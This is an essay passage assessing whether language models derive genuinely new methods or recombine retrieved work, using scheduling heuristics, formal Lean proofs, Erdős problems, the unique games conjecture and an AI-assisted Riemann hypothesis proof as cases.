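The derivation compares neighbouring jobs, so it doesn't cover moving a job several places at once. Nyirenda gives an example with three jobs left to schedule at hour 10. Job 1 needs 41 hours and was due at hour 0, job 2 needs 5 hours and is due at hour 51, and job 3 needs 7 hours and is due at hour 53. The order 1, 2, 3 has a total tardiness of 51 + 5 + 10 = 66 hours. Swapping either pair of neighbours doesn't reduce this total, but moving job 1 to the end reduces it to 63.

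The right order for a pair of jobs depends on when the pair starts. At time 10, job 1 has an index of 51 and job 3 has 53, so job 1 should go first. If job 2 runs before them, they start at time 15, when job 1's index has risen to 56 and job 3 should go first. But if the aim is to minimize the worst single delay, the right order for a pair never depends on the time. Repeated swaps then sort any schedule into the best one, which is why EDD is optimal for that aim.

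Lai and Kuo prove that MDD's total tardiness for $n$ jobs can be up to $n/2$ times the minimum, and give an example that reaches this limit. With 11 jobs, all due at hour 10, one job takes 10 hours and the others take 1 hour each. Every job has an index of 10 at the start. If MDD breaks the tie in favour of the long job, the short jobs finish between 1 and 10 hours late, for a total of 55 hours. Running the short jobs first makes only the long job late, by 10 hours. MDD can do badly even without a tie. If the short jobs are due at hour 11, it has to run the long job first, for a total of 45 hours, while running the short jobs first still gives 10.

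Such cases seem to be rare. In tests by Çetinkaya and colleagues on problems with 20 to 200 jobs, MDD was only about 2% above the optimum on average. The proof gives a limit that holds for every problem, the tests show how the rule usually performs, and neither could have been guessed from the other.

### Derived or remembered

If a language model wrote out this derivation today, that would not show it could have invented MDD, because the rule and the proof have been in print for decades and the model might be recalling both. Showing every step doesn't rule out recall, since the published proof has the same steps. The only convincing test is a problem whose solution the model can't have seen in training or found by searching.

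However, a derivation that uses only familiar steps can still lead to a new method. Splitting an argument into cases and swapping two neighbours are old techniques, but whether a method is new depends on its components, not on the steps of the proof. The first person to derive the MDD index this way would have used known forms of reasoning to obtain a component that was not in the literature. This is a serious answer to the sceptical argument, because a model that knows only published ways of reasoning may still derive an unpublished method.

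### Searching for principles instead of programs

Nguyen, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Back to the Beginning of Heuristic Design*, move program search part of the way toward derivation. In ordinary program search, which they call bottom-up, the model writes down any general lesson only after the computer has scored a program. In their top-down version, the model first writes a design principle and then a program that applies it. The score determines which principles the system keeps and revises. With $K$ for a principle and $\theta$ for a program, the two sequences are:

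$$\text{bottom-up: } \theta_t \to \text{score} \to K_t \to \theta_{t+1} \qquad\quad \text{top-down: } K_t \to \theta_t \to \text{score} \to K_{t+1}$$

The principles come from the model and from earlier rounds, not from retrieved papers.

Nguyen and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why searching for principles might help. Let the excess be how much worse the final heuristic performs on new problems than the best possible one, with losses scaled from 0 to 1. They prove that

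$$\text{top-down excess} \le \delta + \sqrt{\frac{I(K; D)}{2n}}, \qquad \text{bottom-up excess} \le \sqrt{\frac{I(\theta; D)}{2n}}$$

Here $D$ is the set of $n$ training problems, and the mutual information $I$ measures how much information the chosen principle or program contains about them. A high value means that the search may have fitted accidental features of those problems. A short principle usually contains less of this information than a detailed program, but replacing a program with a standard program for the same principle can reduce quality by up to $\delta$.

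Suppose there are 50 training problems, and the chosen program carries 4 nats of information about them but the chosen principle carries only 1. The bottom-up limit is √(4/100) = 0.2, and the top-down limit is $\delta$ + √(1/100) = $\delta$ + 0.1. Top-down search has the better guarantee if $\delta$ is below 0.1. These are only upper limits, so the search with the lower limit could still perform worse. The proof also assumes that each search finds the best candidate for the training problems, which real searches rarely do.

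Top-down search did better than the other approach in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied in the remaining one. The researchers tested both approaches on four routing problems, such as finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities, at three sizes each. They used two kinds of search, one that evolves a population of candidates and one that builds a tree. For round trips through 500 cities, the top-down version of the population search reduced the gap to the best result in the comparison from 11.3% to 5.9%. That best result came from DeepACO, which uses a trained neural network and beat all the heuristic searches on nearly every problem.

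In another test, the researchers ran only half of the programs and kept the rest as unscored examples. Top-down search improved more slowly in training but produced heuristics that did slightly better on new problems. On the largest of these, the gap to the optimum fell from 0.96% to 0.87%. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that scoring fewer programs reduced overfitting to the training problems.

The paper also reports results on four synthetic problems, whose solutions a model is less likely to remember. Top-down search again ranked ahead of bottom-up search, and a combination of the two ranked first. This is some evidence that the advantage doesn't depend on recalling well-known heuristics. But the paper measures performance, not novelty, and many of the principles could be textbook ideas. The system also skips the second step of a derivation, which is to show that a principle follows from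 the definition of the problem. It keeps a principle if a program based on it scored well.

### Replacing the score with a proof

The system in *Agentic Algorithm Design* (Lehre, 2026) designs randomized algorithms for black-box optimization without any performance tests. In black-box optimization, an algorithm can only submit candidate solutions and learn their values, and its runtime is the number of candidates it submits. Each run of the system starts with a description of the problem and with random search, which needs on the order of $2^n$ submissions for a string of $n$ bits.

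The model proposes a new algorithm and writes it in the language of Lean, a program that checks proofs. Early checks reject designs that can't reach every candidate, use no randomness or ignore the values they receive. The model then defines a potential, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far the algorithm is from a solution, and proves limits on how it changes:

- With probability at least $p$, a step lowers the potential by at least $\varepsilon$.
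- With probability at most $p/2$, a step raises it.
- With probability at most $\varepsilon p/4$, a step raises it by more than $\varepsilon$.

The falls contribute at least $\varepsilon p$ per step on average. Small rises cancel at most $\varepsilon p/2$ of this, and large rises, which can't exceed 1, cancel at most $\varepsilon p/4$. The potential therefore falls by at least $\varepsilon p/4$ per step on average, so the expected time to reach a solution is at most $4/(\varepsilon p)$. This bound also requires some chance of jumping straight to a solution. If $\varepsilon$ and $p$ are both 1/100, the expected number of submissions is at most 40,000, compared with about $10^{30}$ for random search on 100 bits.

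Across eight types of problem, 12 of 15 runs with leading models ended with a limit that Lean had checked. On the CycleUncover problem, the new algorithm needs on the order of $n^2$ submissions, while a standard evolutionary algorithm needs exponentially many. The model could also exploit the structure of problems that Lehre had anonymized, which makes simple recall less likely.

Without the separate stages Lehre designed, the model either copied random search or left its proof incomplete. The stages follow the way researchers in this field work, and the library already contained the main theorem about potentials. Alan Bundy's point about creative programs applies here, because a human had done much of the hard work by setting up the search space. Beating one standard algorithm also doesn't show that the new one is absent from the literature.

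Kim, Ryu and Das Gupta (2026), in *A Domain-Specific Harness for End-to-End Automation of Optimization Research*, have a stronger case for a new component. Their system, AutoOPT, designs gradient methods, which look for the minimum of a function by repeatedly using its slope. A table of step sizes $h_{i,j}$ defines an $N$-step method:

$$x_i = x_{i-1} - \sum_{j=0}^{i-1} h_{i,j}\, g_j$$

Here $g_j$ is the slope at the earlier point $x_j$. The formal problem is to choose the table with the best worst-case result over a class of functions. A numerical solver finds good step sizes for particular values of $N$. A language model then looks for a formula that matches these step sizes and a proof that the formula works. Lean checks the proof, and human experts interpret the result.

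One of the resulting methods is for smooth convex functions. After $N$ steps, it guarantees that

$$\lVert \nabla f(x_N) \rVert^2 \le \frac{\varpi^4 L^2 \lVert x_0 - x_\star \rVert^2}{(N+1)^4}$$

The left side is the squared slope at the final point, $L$ is the limit on how fast the slope can change, and the last factor in the numerator is the squared distance from the starting point to the minimum. The constant $\varpi$, about 2.622, plays the same role for a figure-eight curve called the lemniscate as π does for a circle. After nine steps, the squared slope is at most 0.0047 times $L^2$ times the squared starting distance.

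Earlier methods already shrank the squared slope at the best possible rate, $1/N^4$. The new method improves the constant by a factor of about 1.35, which is a modest gain. But the researchers, who are specialists in the field, know of no earlier work that connects the lemniscate constant and its related functions to optimization. Lean has also checked that the method works, so it is a good candidate for extrapolation. The model is only partly responsible for the result, since the solver found the numbers and the researchers chose the class of methods and built the tools. None of the four stages is a literature search, so the result provides little evidence about retrieval.

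Most of the recent AI-assisted results in this field that *Peppy* (2026) lists are new theorems about known methods. One, for example, concerns the convergence of Nesterov's accelerated gradient method, and two others show how slow plain gradient descent must be.

### Systems that both derive and retrieve

*ReasFlow* uses retrieval at every stage. One agent designs an algorithm, another proves how fast it converges, and a third checks the proof and rejects it for any flaw. The system stores proof techniques on "knowledge cards" that describe when each technique applies, what it assumes and how to carry it out.

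A typical card covers the average of many noisy measurements. If 100 computers estimate the same quantity with independent errors of variance σ², their average has a variance of at most σ²/100. Models without the card often used a general inequality that ignores independence and gives a bound of σ². Both bounds are correct, but the second is 100 times as large and leads to a much weaker theorem. According to the paper, the proof-writing agent did about as well with these cards as with the original papers.

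In one case, researchers gave the system a short idea and a few references about federated learning, in which many devices train a model together without sharing their data. To save memory and communication, the devices update the model in a small subspace that changes over time. The system designed an update that carries corrections from one subspace to the next. According to the paper, when there is no random noise, the error after $T$ rounds shrinks in proportion to $1/T$, compared with $1/\sqrt{T}$ for the best earlier method of this kind. After 10,000 rounds, these factors are 1/10,000 and 1/100, ignoring constants.

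If the update is new and the proof is right, a retrieval-grounded system has produced a method that goes beyond recombination. Neither condition is certain. The system's developers, not independent specialists, compared the update with earlier work. The proof is in ordinary mathematical language, and the paper warns that such proofs may contain errors even after the automatic check.

The system in *Danus* proves theorems in pure mathematics. Several worker agents attack a problem in parallel, and a separate verifier, also a language model, checks each statement they propose. The system adds each accepted statement to a shared graph, with its proof and links to the facts it depends on. If a fact turns out to be wrong, the system removes it and everything that depends on it. All the agents can search the mathematical literature.

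One problem was to determine whether a certain whole number, which describes the singular points of a geometric space, stays bounded across a family of such spaces. Experts would normally use the tools of birational geometry. Danus instead reformulated the problem in commutative algebra, then reformulated the core of that problem in real algebraic geometry, where it used a classical inequality about determinants. The experts said this changed their view of the methods available for such questions. Each tool was already known, so Danus was recombining existing knowledge, though from unusually distant fields.

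Another case comes close to the test that rules out recall. The researchers gave Danus a problem about matroids, which are abstract models of linear dependence. One of the researchers had already solved it in a paper that was not yet public and was withheld from the system. Danus constructed the required object in five days, building a shared graph of 3,157 facts, of which the final proof used 664. An earlier system with the same worker and verifier models but no shared graph had failed three times. Danus was not the first to find this construction, but it can't have copied the answer, so the result was P-creative in Boden's terms.

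Danus first solved an easier version of the matroid problem that allowed fractions where the original required whole numbers, and it solved the original only after the human experts pointed this out. The final paper's justification of one lemma was incomplete, although the lemma is true.

Retrieval caused some errors in other cases. In one proof, Danus relied on a published definition of "nilpotent" that was wrong. The verifier didn't catch this because it treats cited references as correct. After human experts noticed the mistake, Danus removed 23 facts, found a correct reference and rebuilt the proof. In the problem about singular points, Danus misread "dimension ≥ 3" in a PDF as "dimension > 3" and got stuck on the three-dimensional case.

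The paper concludes that adding more workers doesn't help when a solution needs an idea that no single call to the model proposes. Its main example doesn't clearly support this. In a problem about foliations, which divide a space into layers, Danus solved the three harder cases but failed on the two easier ones. An expert then suggested using the foliated minimal model program, and Danus finished the proof. The missing idea was an existing technique, so better retrieval might have been enough.

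### Would retrieval have fixed the failed proofs?

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, argue that retrieval addresses only one of the main ways in which AI-written proofs fail. They started from First Proof, a set of ten questions that mathematicians had met in their own research. From the mathematicians' reports on the AI answers, they identified four kinds of failure:

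- The model invents a citation.
- It relies on an important claim without proving it or citing a source.
- It solves an easier problem than the one it was given.
- It gets each local step right but never shows that the steps fit together.

They then examined eight proofs that Gemini 2.5 Flash had written for three of the questions, and none was correct. They found no confirmed case of an invented citation, but all eight proofs relied on an unsupported claim. In one, the model asserted that two probability distributions were equivalent and called this "a fundamental result in constructive field theory". The claim is false in three dimensions, and the question tested whether the model would recognize that.

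Banerjee and Bhattacharjee conclude that retrieval would not have fixed any of these proofs. They acknowledge that their experiment can't test this directly, because the model worked without retrieved papers. A system that searched for evidence on each claim might have found that this one was false. But Banerjee and Bhattacharjee are right that adding papers to the prompt doesn't force a model to check its assertions against them. The sample was also tiny, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was weaker than the models that First Proof had tested. *Danus* mentions a newer system, ProofCouncil, that solved six of the ten problems in First Proof's second set, allowing for minor revisions.

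The evidence doesn't support the idea that derivation can replace retrieval. ReasFlow and Danus retrieve techniques and facts while they reason, and the systems without a literature search depend on knowledge that experts built into them. A direct test would be to run ReasFlow or Danus with search switched off and everything else unchanged.

Derivation changes how a system uses the papers. When a model combines methods from its literature set, their components become parts of the output. In a derivation, a paper may supply only a step in the argument. For example, the card about independent errors can help prove that an algorithm converges quickly without contributing any part of the algorithm.

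### What formal proof adds

A formal proof shows that a theorem follows from its stated assumptions. This matters because errors can survive in published mathematics for years, even about a rule as simple as MDD. *A note on a well-known dispatching rule to minimize total tardiness* (Naidu, 2003) corrected an earlier result about the rule's relation to optimal schedules. In Lean, the model has to prove each claim or list it as an assumption, even if the claim sounds like common knowledge or appears in a paper. Lehre checked the listed assumptions for several of his results and found only Lean's standard axioms.

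But Lean doesn't check whether the theorem is the one people wanted. If a model states an easier problem and proves it correctly, the proof passes. A formal proof of the fractional version of the matroid problem, for example, would have been valid but left the original question open. Someone still has to read the definitions and the final statement, though that is usually much less work than checking the whole proof.

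A correct guarantee also doesn't make a method useful. Lehre's measure of efficiency counts submissions but not the computation between them, so an algorithm could do an enormous calculation before each submission and still have an excellent guarantee. Of the 12 runs that ended with a checked limit, only nine had a polynomial limit that didn't rely on such uncounted work. MDD performed well in tests, even though its worst-case limit of $n/2$ would suggest a poor rule.

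Formal proof also can't establish novelty. Lean would accept the derivation of MDD whether a model had worked it out or copied it from Lai and Kuo. Models can now write formal proofs even for long-open problems, but specialists still have to search the earlier literature to find out whether a method is new.

The proof can make that search more efficient. Researchers can delete a component and see whether Lean still accepts the guarantee. If it does, the guarantee doesn't depend on that component, and they have less reason to look for the component's precedents. If the proof fails, they can see which step used the component, though a different proof might not need it.

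## What AI results in mathematics show about new methods

No paper contains the answer to an open problem, so a model can't solve one by copying. A correct solution is therefore better evidence of what a model can do than a proposal that only sounds original. But the solution may still rely entirely on published techniques. Specialists have given very different verdicts on the AI results of 2025 and 2026. They found that people had already published some of the solutions, but one specialist had never seen one of the constructions before.

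### "Open" problems that people had already solved

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that lists about 1,200 of the thousands of problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős and marks each as open or solved. "Open" means only that Bloom doesn't know of a solution. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten of the open problems. Bloom replied that GPT-5 had found papers he hadn't known about, in which people had already solved them. The model had searched the literature well, but the executive had mistaken existing solutions for new ones.

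Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes a similar mistake two months later. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, two enthusiasts, used GPT-5.2 to produce a proof for Problem 333, which concerns sums of sets of integers. Barreto posted the proof, claiming that this was the first time a language model had solved an Erdős problem on its own. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem in a 1977 paper. GPT-5.2 may have reproduced Erdős's argument from its training data or derived it independently. If it derived the argument independently, the proof was P-creative in Boden's terms, but it was not historically new either way.

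In January 2026, Barreto and Price succeeded with Problem 728, for which nobody could find an earlier proof. The same month, a team led by Google DeepMind ran the Gemini model on 700 problems that Bloom listed as open. Of the 13 it could mark as settled, the team solved four and found old, forgotten solutions to the other nine. So an obscure problem may well have a solution that has been overlooked, even when a specialist keeps the list.

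Barreto and Price also noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress if they told it that a problem was unsolved, so they learned to make the problem sound easier than it was. A model might likewise make less progress if it retrieves a paper that lists the problem as open. This is only a guess, but it would be easy to test.

### Points one unit apart

The unit-distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs that can be exactly one unit apart among $n$ points on a plane. With neighbouring points one unit apart, nine points in a row give eight such pairs, and a three-by-three grid gives 12. In a large square grid with the same spacing, nearly every point has four neighbours one unit away. Each pair is shared by two points, so there are about $2n$ pairs.

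In 1946 Erdős found that a finer grid does better. Suppose the spacing is one fifth of a unit. Two points are then one unit apart if they differ by $a$ steps across and $b$ steps up, with $a^2 + b^2 = 25$. There are 12 such moves: (±5, 0), (0, ±5), (±3, ±4) and (±4, ±3). That gives about $6n$ pairs. If a unit is √1105 steps there are 32 moves and about $16n$ pairs, but points near the edge lose partners, so a finer grid needs more points before it pays off. The best choice of spacing gives about

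$$n^{1 + c/\log\log n}$$

pairs, where $c$ is a positive constant. The exponent approaches 1 as $n$ grows, so the gain over a plain grid is slight. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. To disprove this, someone had to find a fixed number δ above zero and arrangements of arbitrarily many points with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs. In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model found them.

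Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* describes the model's construction as the flattened shadow of a grid in a higher dimension. A ten-dimensional cube shows why such shadows help. It has 1,024 corners, each joined to ten others, and its shadow can be drawn on paper so that every edge is one unit long and the edges run in ten different directions. This gives 10 × 1,024 / 2 = 5,120 pairs of points one unit apart, whereas a plain 32-by-32 grid, which also has 1,024 points, gives 1,984. For very large $n$, the cube gives fewer such pairs than Erdős's fine grid. The model used a more elaborate lattice from algebraic number theory, the study of number systems that extend the whole numbers. The lattice's symmetries put far more pairs at the same distance.

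Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told Scientific American that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". The tools were known, but their use on this problem seemed to be new. Melanie Matchett Wood, a Harvard mathematician who assessed the proof, said the literature contained very similar ideas that the model had not credited. She also thought the experts who examined the proof would have found a counterexample themselves if they had spent the same time looking for one. Most mathematicians believed Erdős and had tried to prove him right.

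The unit-distance problem was famous, but few people had tried to disprove the conjecture. In that respect, the result is a little like FunSearch's packing rule, which solved a problem nobody had studied. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the assessors, thought that AI systems had an advantage not only in trying every known method but also in persisting for longer in difficult territory. Daniel Litt, who also verified the proof, suspected that other cases where experts had missed a fairly simple approach would turn out to be "not that rare".

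Mathematicians still found something to reuse in the construction. Quanta Magazine reports that four of them, including Bloom, soon used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, about sums and products. The procedure counts as a new method because it works on a second problem and was not in use before. However, its components were known, and Wood's comment suggests that parts of the combination were too, so it is an example of valuable recombination.

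OpenAI staff gave a general-purpose reasoning model the conjecture and asked whether Erdős was right. Neither magazine reports whether the model could search the literature, and outside experts saw only an edited version of its reasoning. So nobody outside the company can tell whether the model looked up the uncredited ideas, remembered them or worked them out independently.

Henry Yuen, a specialist in quantum information, had a similar impression of one of the ten results that OpenAI announced that August. It concerned games for two players who share quantum particles but can't communicate. If they win one game with probability 0.9, they would win 50 independent games with probability $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%, but playing all 50 at once may allow a better strategy. Yuen had proved in 2016 that the probability of winning every game falls at least polynomially with the number of games, and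 the OpenAI proof showed that it falls exponentially.

Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, writes that the new proof starts where his earlier paper stopped and uses techniques probably known to specialists in operator theory. He presumed the proof was correct but couldn't see why anyone would have thought of the approach. OpenAI's account of the reasoning goes from the problem statement to the key step by "a leap of intuition." It is unclear whether his earlier paper was in the prompt, but the proof depends on it either way.

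### The October 2026 release

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the papers to an internal frontier model. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The table uses figures from Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), who say in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems.

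| | Number | Share of 372 | Share of problems posed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems with a published result | 372 | 100% | 9.3% |
| Full solutions, by OpenAI's count | about 234 | 63% | 5.9% |
| Results with a complete Lean proof | about 156 | 42% | 3.9% |
| Counterexamples | 78 | 21% | 2.0% |
| Results with the prompt published | 10 | 2.7% | 0.3% |

By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. Nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements in Lean matched the original problems. The average result took about three hours of computing and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000.

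Nearly four fifths of the results were general proofs or disproofs, so the model did more than look for counterexamples, which can be single objects that a long search happens to reach. But a general proof can be as derivative as a counterexample, and the figures don't include a count of new techniques. Only ten prompts are public, so outsiders can't check whether the model received papers for the other 362 problems, and it isn't clear whether it could search for papers itself.

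The most celebrated result in the release concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2. Mathematicians had been unable to rule out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1. The model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8, a statement weaker than the Riemann hypothesis and known as the quasi-Riemann hypothesis.

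This limits the error in the predicted number of primes below $x$ to at most $x^{7/8}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. There are about $10^{38}$ primes below $10^{40}$, and the new limit is about $10^{35}$. The full Riemann hypothesis would lower it to about $10^{20}$.

Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said the AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis would be "an instant Fields Medal" if a person had written it, The Straits Times reports in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026). But specialists found no new concepts in it. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the proof uses, calls it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Leech and colleagues note that the paper proves a new sieve (a tool for counting primes and similar numbers) but describes its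 contribution as making two existing comparison methods compatible.

A new sieve is arguably a new component, so the specialists' verdict depends partly on how finely they divide the proof. Still, the verdict surprised mathematicians more than a new idea would have, because they had long expected progress on this problem to need new concepts. A result's importance seems to be a poor guide to how new its components are.

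### A new code for unique games

The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture from the same release received the opposite verdict. A unique game is a colouring puzzle on a network. Each point gets one of $k$ colours, and every link has a rule that matches each colour at one end with exactly one colour at the other. The aim is to satisfy as many rules as possible.

If some colouring satisfies every rule, it is easy to find. An algorithm can pick a colour for one point, follow the links to work out the rest, and start again with another colour for that point if it reaches a contradiction. In a connected network this takes at most $k$ attempts. The method fails if even 1% of the rules are wrong, because a chain of deductions then uses a wrong rule about once every hundred steps.

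Subhash Khot conjectured in 2002 that for every ε above zero, there is a number of colours for which it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which some colouring satisfies at least a fraction $1 - \varepsilon$ of the rules from puzzles in which no colouring satisfies more than a fraction ε. If he is right, then with ε = 0.01 it is hard to tell puzzles where at least 99% of the rules can be satisfied together from puzzles where at most 1% can.

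The conjecture would settle the limits of many approximation algorithms. The Max-Cut problem, for instance, is to divide a network's points into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A standard algorithm always achieves at least 87.8% of the maximum. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing 87.9% is NP-hard.

Proofs in this area often replace each colour with a string of bits, called a codeword, that a test can check by reading only a few bits. In the classic "long code" for ten colours, the codeword has one entry for each of the 1,024 possible strings of ten bits. For the third colour, the entry for each string is that string's third bit. A noise test picks a string at random, flips each of its bits with a probability of 5%, and checks whether the entries for the original and altered strings match. A codeword passes 95% of the time because its entries depend on only one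 bit of the string. A table that records whether each string has an odd number of ones passes only about 67% of the time because its entries depend on all ten bits. The test can therefore distinguish a table that encodes one colour from a table that combines all ten.

Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, read the proof on the night of the release. Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quotes her messages in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". The code is a recursive construction, which she described as "alien craziness", and it differs from both the long code and a later alternative called the short code.

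She was scathing about the exposition. The paper invoked earlier results without explaining why they applied despite known impossibility theorems. Its citations were often irrelevant, so they are little help in tracing where the code came from. She had to ask another OpenAI model to assemble the basic properties of the noise test from claims scattered across the paper.

The code is the best candidate so far for a new component in a proof by a language model. Lean has checked the proof, so the component works, and Moshkovitz, a leading specialist, did not recognize it. But she was giving a first reaction and had not searched the literature, and Aaronson noted the next day that almost nobody had understood any of the new proofs. Moshkovitz also suspects that a more natural code might do the same job, which would make the new code less important, though still new.

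Human researchers were working on the same problem. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists hurried to publish their own milestone result when they heard rumours of the AI proof. The model may therefore have benefited from a field that was already close to an answer.

Another paper in the release gives a method for multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices in on the order of $n^{9/4}$ steps, where the best earlier methods needed about $n^{2.37}$. For $n$ = 10,000, that is about a third as many steps, ignoring constant factors, which tend to be enormous for such algorithms. Aaronson says the method uses a completely different approach from earlier work. If specialists confirm this, it is another candidate for extrapolation, and it is closer than a proof to what most people mean by a new method.

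### The Riemann hypothesis

The proof of the full Riemann hypothesis followed within seven weeks. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked on it with Anthropic's model Claude and released it on November 20, 2026, as 17 million lines of Lean code. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that there is no readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

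The proof is correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code. Two separate tools confirmed that it proved the expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, Lean's main shared library of definitions and theorems. Several independently written proof checkers also accepted the proof.

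Most of what is known about the ideas behind the proof comes from a short note by Alpöge, quoted at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). According to the note, the proof descends from Stepanov's argument for a version of the hypothesis that had been proved long before. That version involves bounding the number of solutions an equation can have in a finite number system.

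Stepanov's argument constructs a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree $D$ has at most $D$ zeros, counting repetitions. If it has a zero of multiplicity $M$ at each of $N$ solutions, then

$$M N \le D, \qquad \text{so} \qquad N \le \frac{D}{M}$$

With $D$ = 1,000 and $M$ = 20, there are at most 50 solutions. A higher multiplicity gives a tighter limit. But multiplicity is defined using derivatives, and nobody knew what it would mean to differentiate a whole number.

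Alpöge says he was combining two quite different ideas, one of them "already new and shocking", in a simplified setting, and had guided Claude to the corresponding setting for the real problem. They then considered chains of theta lifts. A theta lift is an established way of turning one highly symmetric function into another, and each lift in the chain would imitate one degree of multiplicity. For a sum over the primes up to $X$, Claude suggested a chain of √$X$ lifts, which would be 1,000 lifts if $X$ is a million.

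Theta lifts and Stepanov's argument were both known, but using a long chain of theta lifts to replace the multiplicity in Stepanov's argument looks like a new component, much as the modified due date index was. If Alpöge's account is accurate, he and Claude share the credit for this component, since he chose the direction and the setting, and Claude supplied the length of the chain and much of what followed. However, he works for the company that makes Claude, and his note is more a celebration than a record of who contributed what.

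Specialists can't yet judge where the ideas came from. Torres reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. That is consistent with recombination on a huge scale, but the argument may also contain new components. In Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, one expert said that Alpöge's outline "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that only the Lean proof made it credible. Nobody can compare the method with earlier work until someone extracts it from the 17 million lines.

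The project drew on published work. Alpöge's timeline starts with a result that OpenAI released on October 6 and ends 41 days later, so he was building on another model's output. Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis in August, but that attempt led to a weaker result about the zeta function, which Anthropic described as extending the reach of mathematicians' ideas. It isn't clear whether Claude could search the literature in the later work, or which papers Alpöge gave it. Even without a search tool, a model that works with an expert for weeks receives a lot of knowledge that the expert has selected. Quanta Magazine considers the expert's guidance the main difference from other recent AI proofs, since his expertise seems to have been necessary.

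### From these proofs to retrieval-grounded systems

The unique games proof is strong evidence that a language model supplied with known components can produce a new one, and the Riemann proof probably is too. Nobody has shown whether retrieval played a part in either proof, so they are only indirect evidence about systems that search the literature.

If OpenAI's model searched for papers while it worked on unique games, a retrieval-grounded system has already produced what looks like a new component. If it didn't, a retrieval-grounded system built on the same model would start with the same ability to produce one, but retrieved papers might make it less likely to use that ability, just as strong starting code narrowed program search. For example, a model with ten papers on the long code in its prompt might have spent its three hours trying to improve the long code.

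Retrieval could also help with such problems. The unit-distance construction and Yuen's problem both needed tools from a distant field, and a good search could find those tools when a model doesn't produce them on its own. The failures among the Erdős problems came from too little searching. A search for Problem 333 could have turned up the 1977 paper before anyone announced a discovery.

OpenAI could settle much of this by giving the same model 100 open problems twice, once with literature search and once without, and asking specialists to look for new components in the proofs without telling them which runs used search. At $100 to $1,000 per attempt, the 200 runs would cost $20,000 to $200,000. Reading the proofs would cost far more. The test would also need many problems, because at a success rate of 9.3%, 100 problems would yield only about nine results in each group.

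The 2026 results are also a selected sample. The unique games code came from one of about 4,000 problems, and nobody knows how many of the other 371 results contain anything comparable. These cases can refute the claim that models never extrapolate, but they are weak evidence of how often models do.

### Why mathematics may be different

Unlikely ideas are more worth trying in mathematics than in most fields, because a checker can identify the few that work. Suppose an approach succeeds in 1% of attempts. Then 300 attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one success, which a perfect checker will find. An automatic reviewer that accepts every good attempt but also 5% of the bad ones would pass about three good attempts and 15 bad ones. An accepted attempt would then have a one-in-six chance of being right, compared with one in 100 for an attempt chosen at random.

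Research proposals usually lack a dependable test, because automatic judges are unreliable and real tests are slow. Developers who want reliable output therefore have good reason to favor safe combinations of existing ideas, even if the underlying model could do something bolder. Part of the gap between the mathematical results and the studies of proposals may come from this lack of testing rather than from the models' lack of ideas.

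Reinforcement learning adds to the difference. When a problem has a checkable answer, developers can compute a reward for every attempt, so they can train models on huge numbers of such problems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for anything "you can definitely test". That would include much of algorithm design, where a computer can run each candidate. However, a test score is weaker evidence than a proof, because a program can score well by exploiting flaws in the test or fitting the test problems too closely.

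People also chose the questions in all these cases. Khot's conjecture specified exactly what a solution had to prove, and decades of research had shown that the answer would matter. A system that proposes research has to find a question worth asking before it can look for a method. Gangloff's objection also applies here, because a new error-correcting code is still a code. Even the unique games proof therefore doesn't show a model inventing a new category of mathematical object. But the model did have to find the code, since the conjecture didn't mention any.
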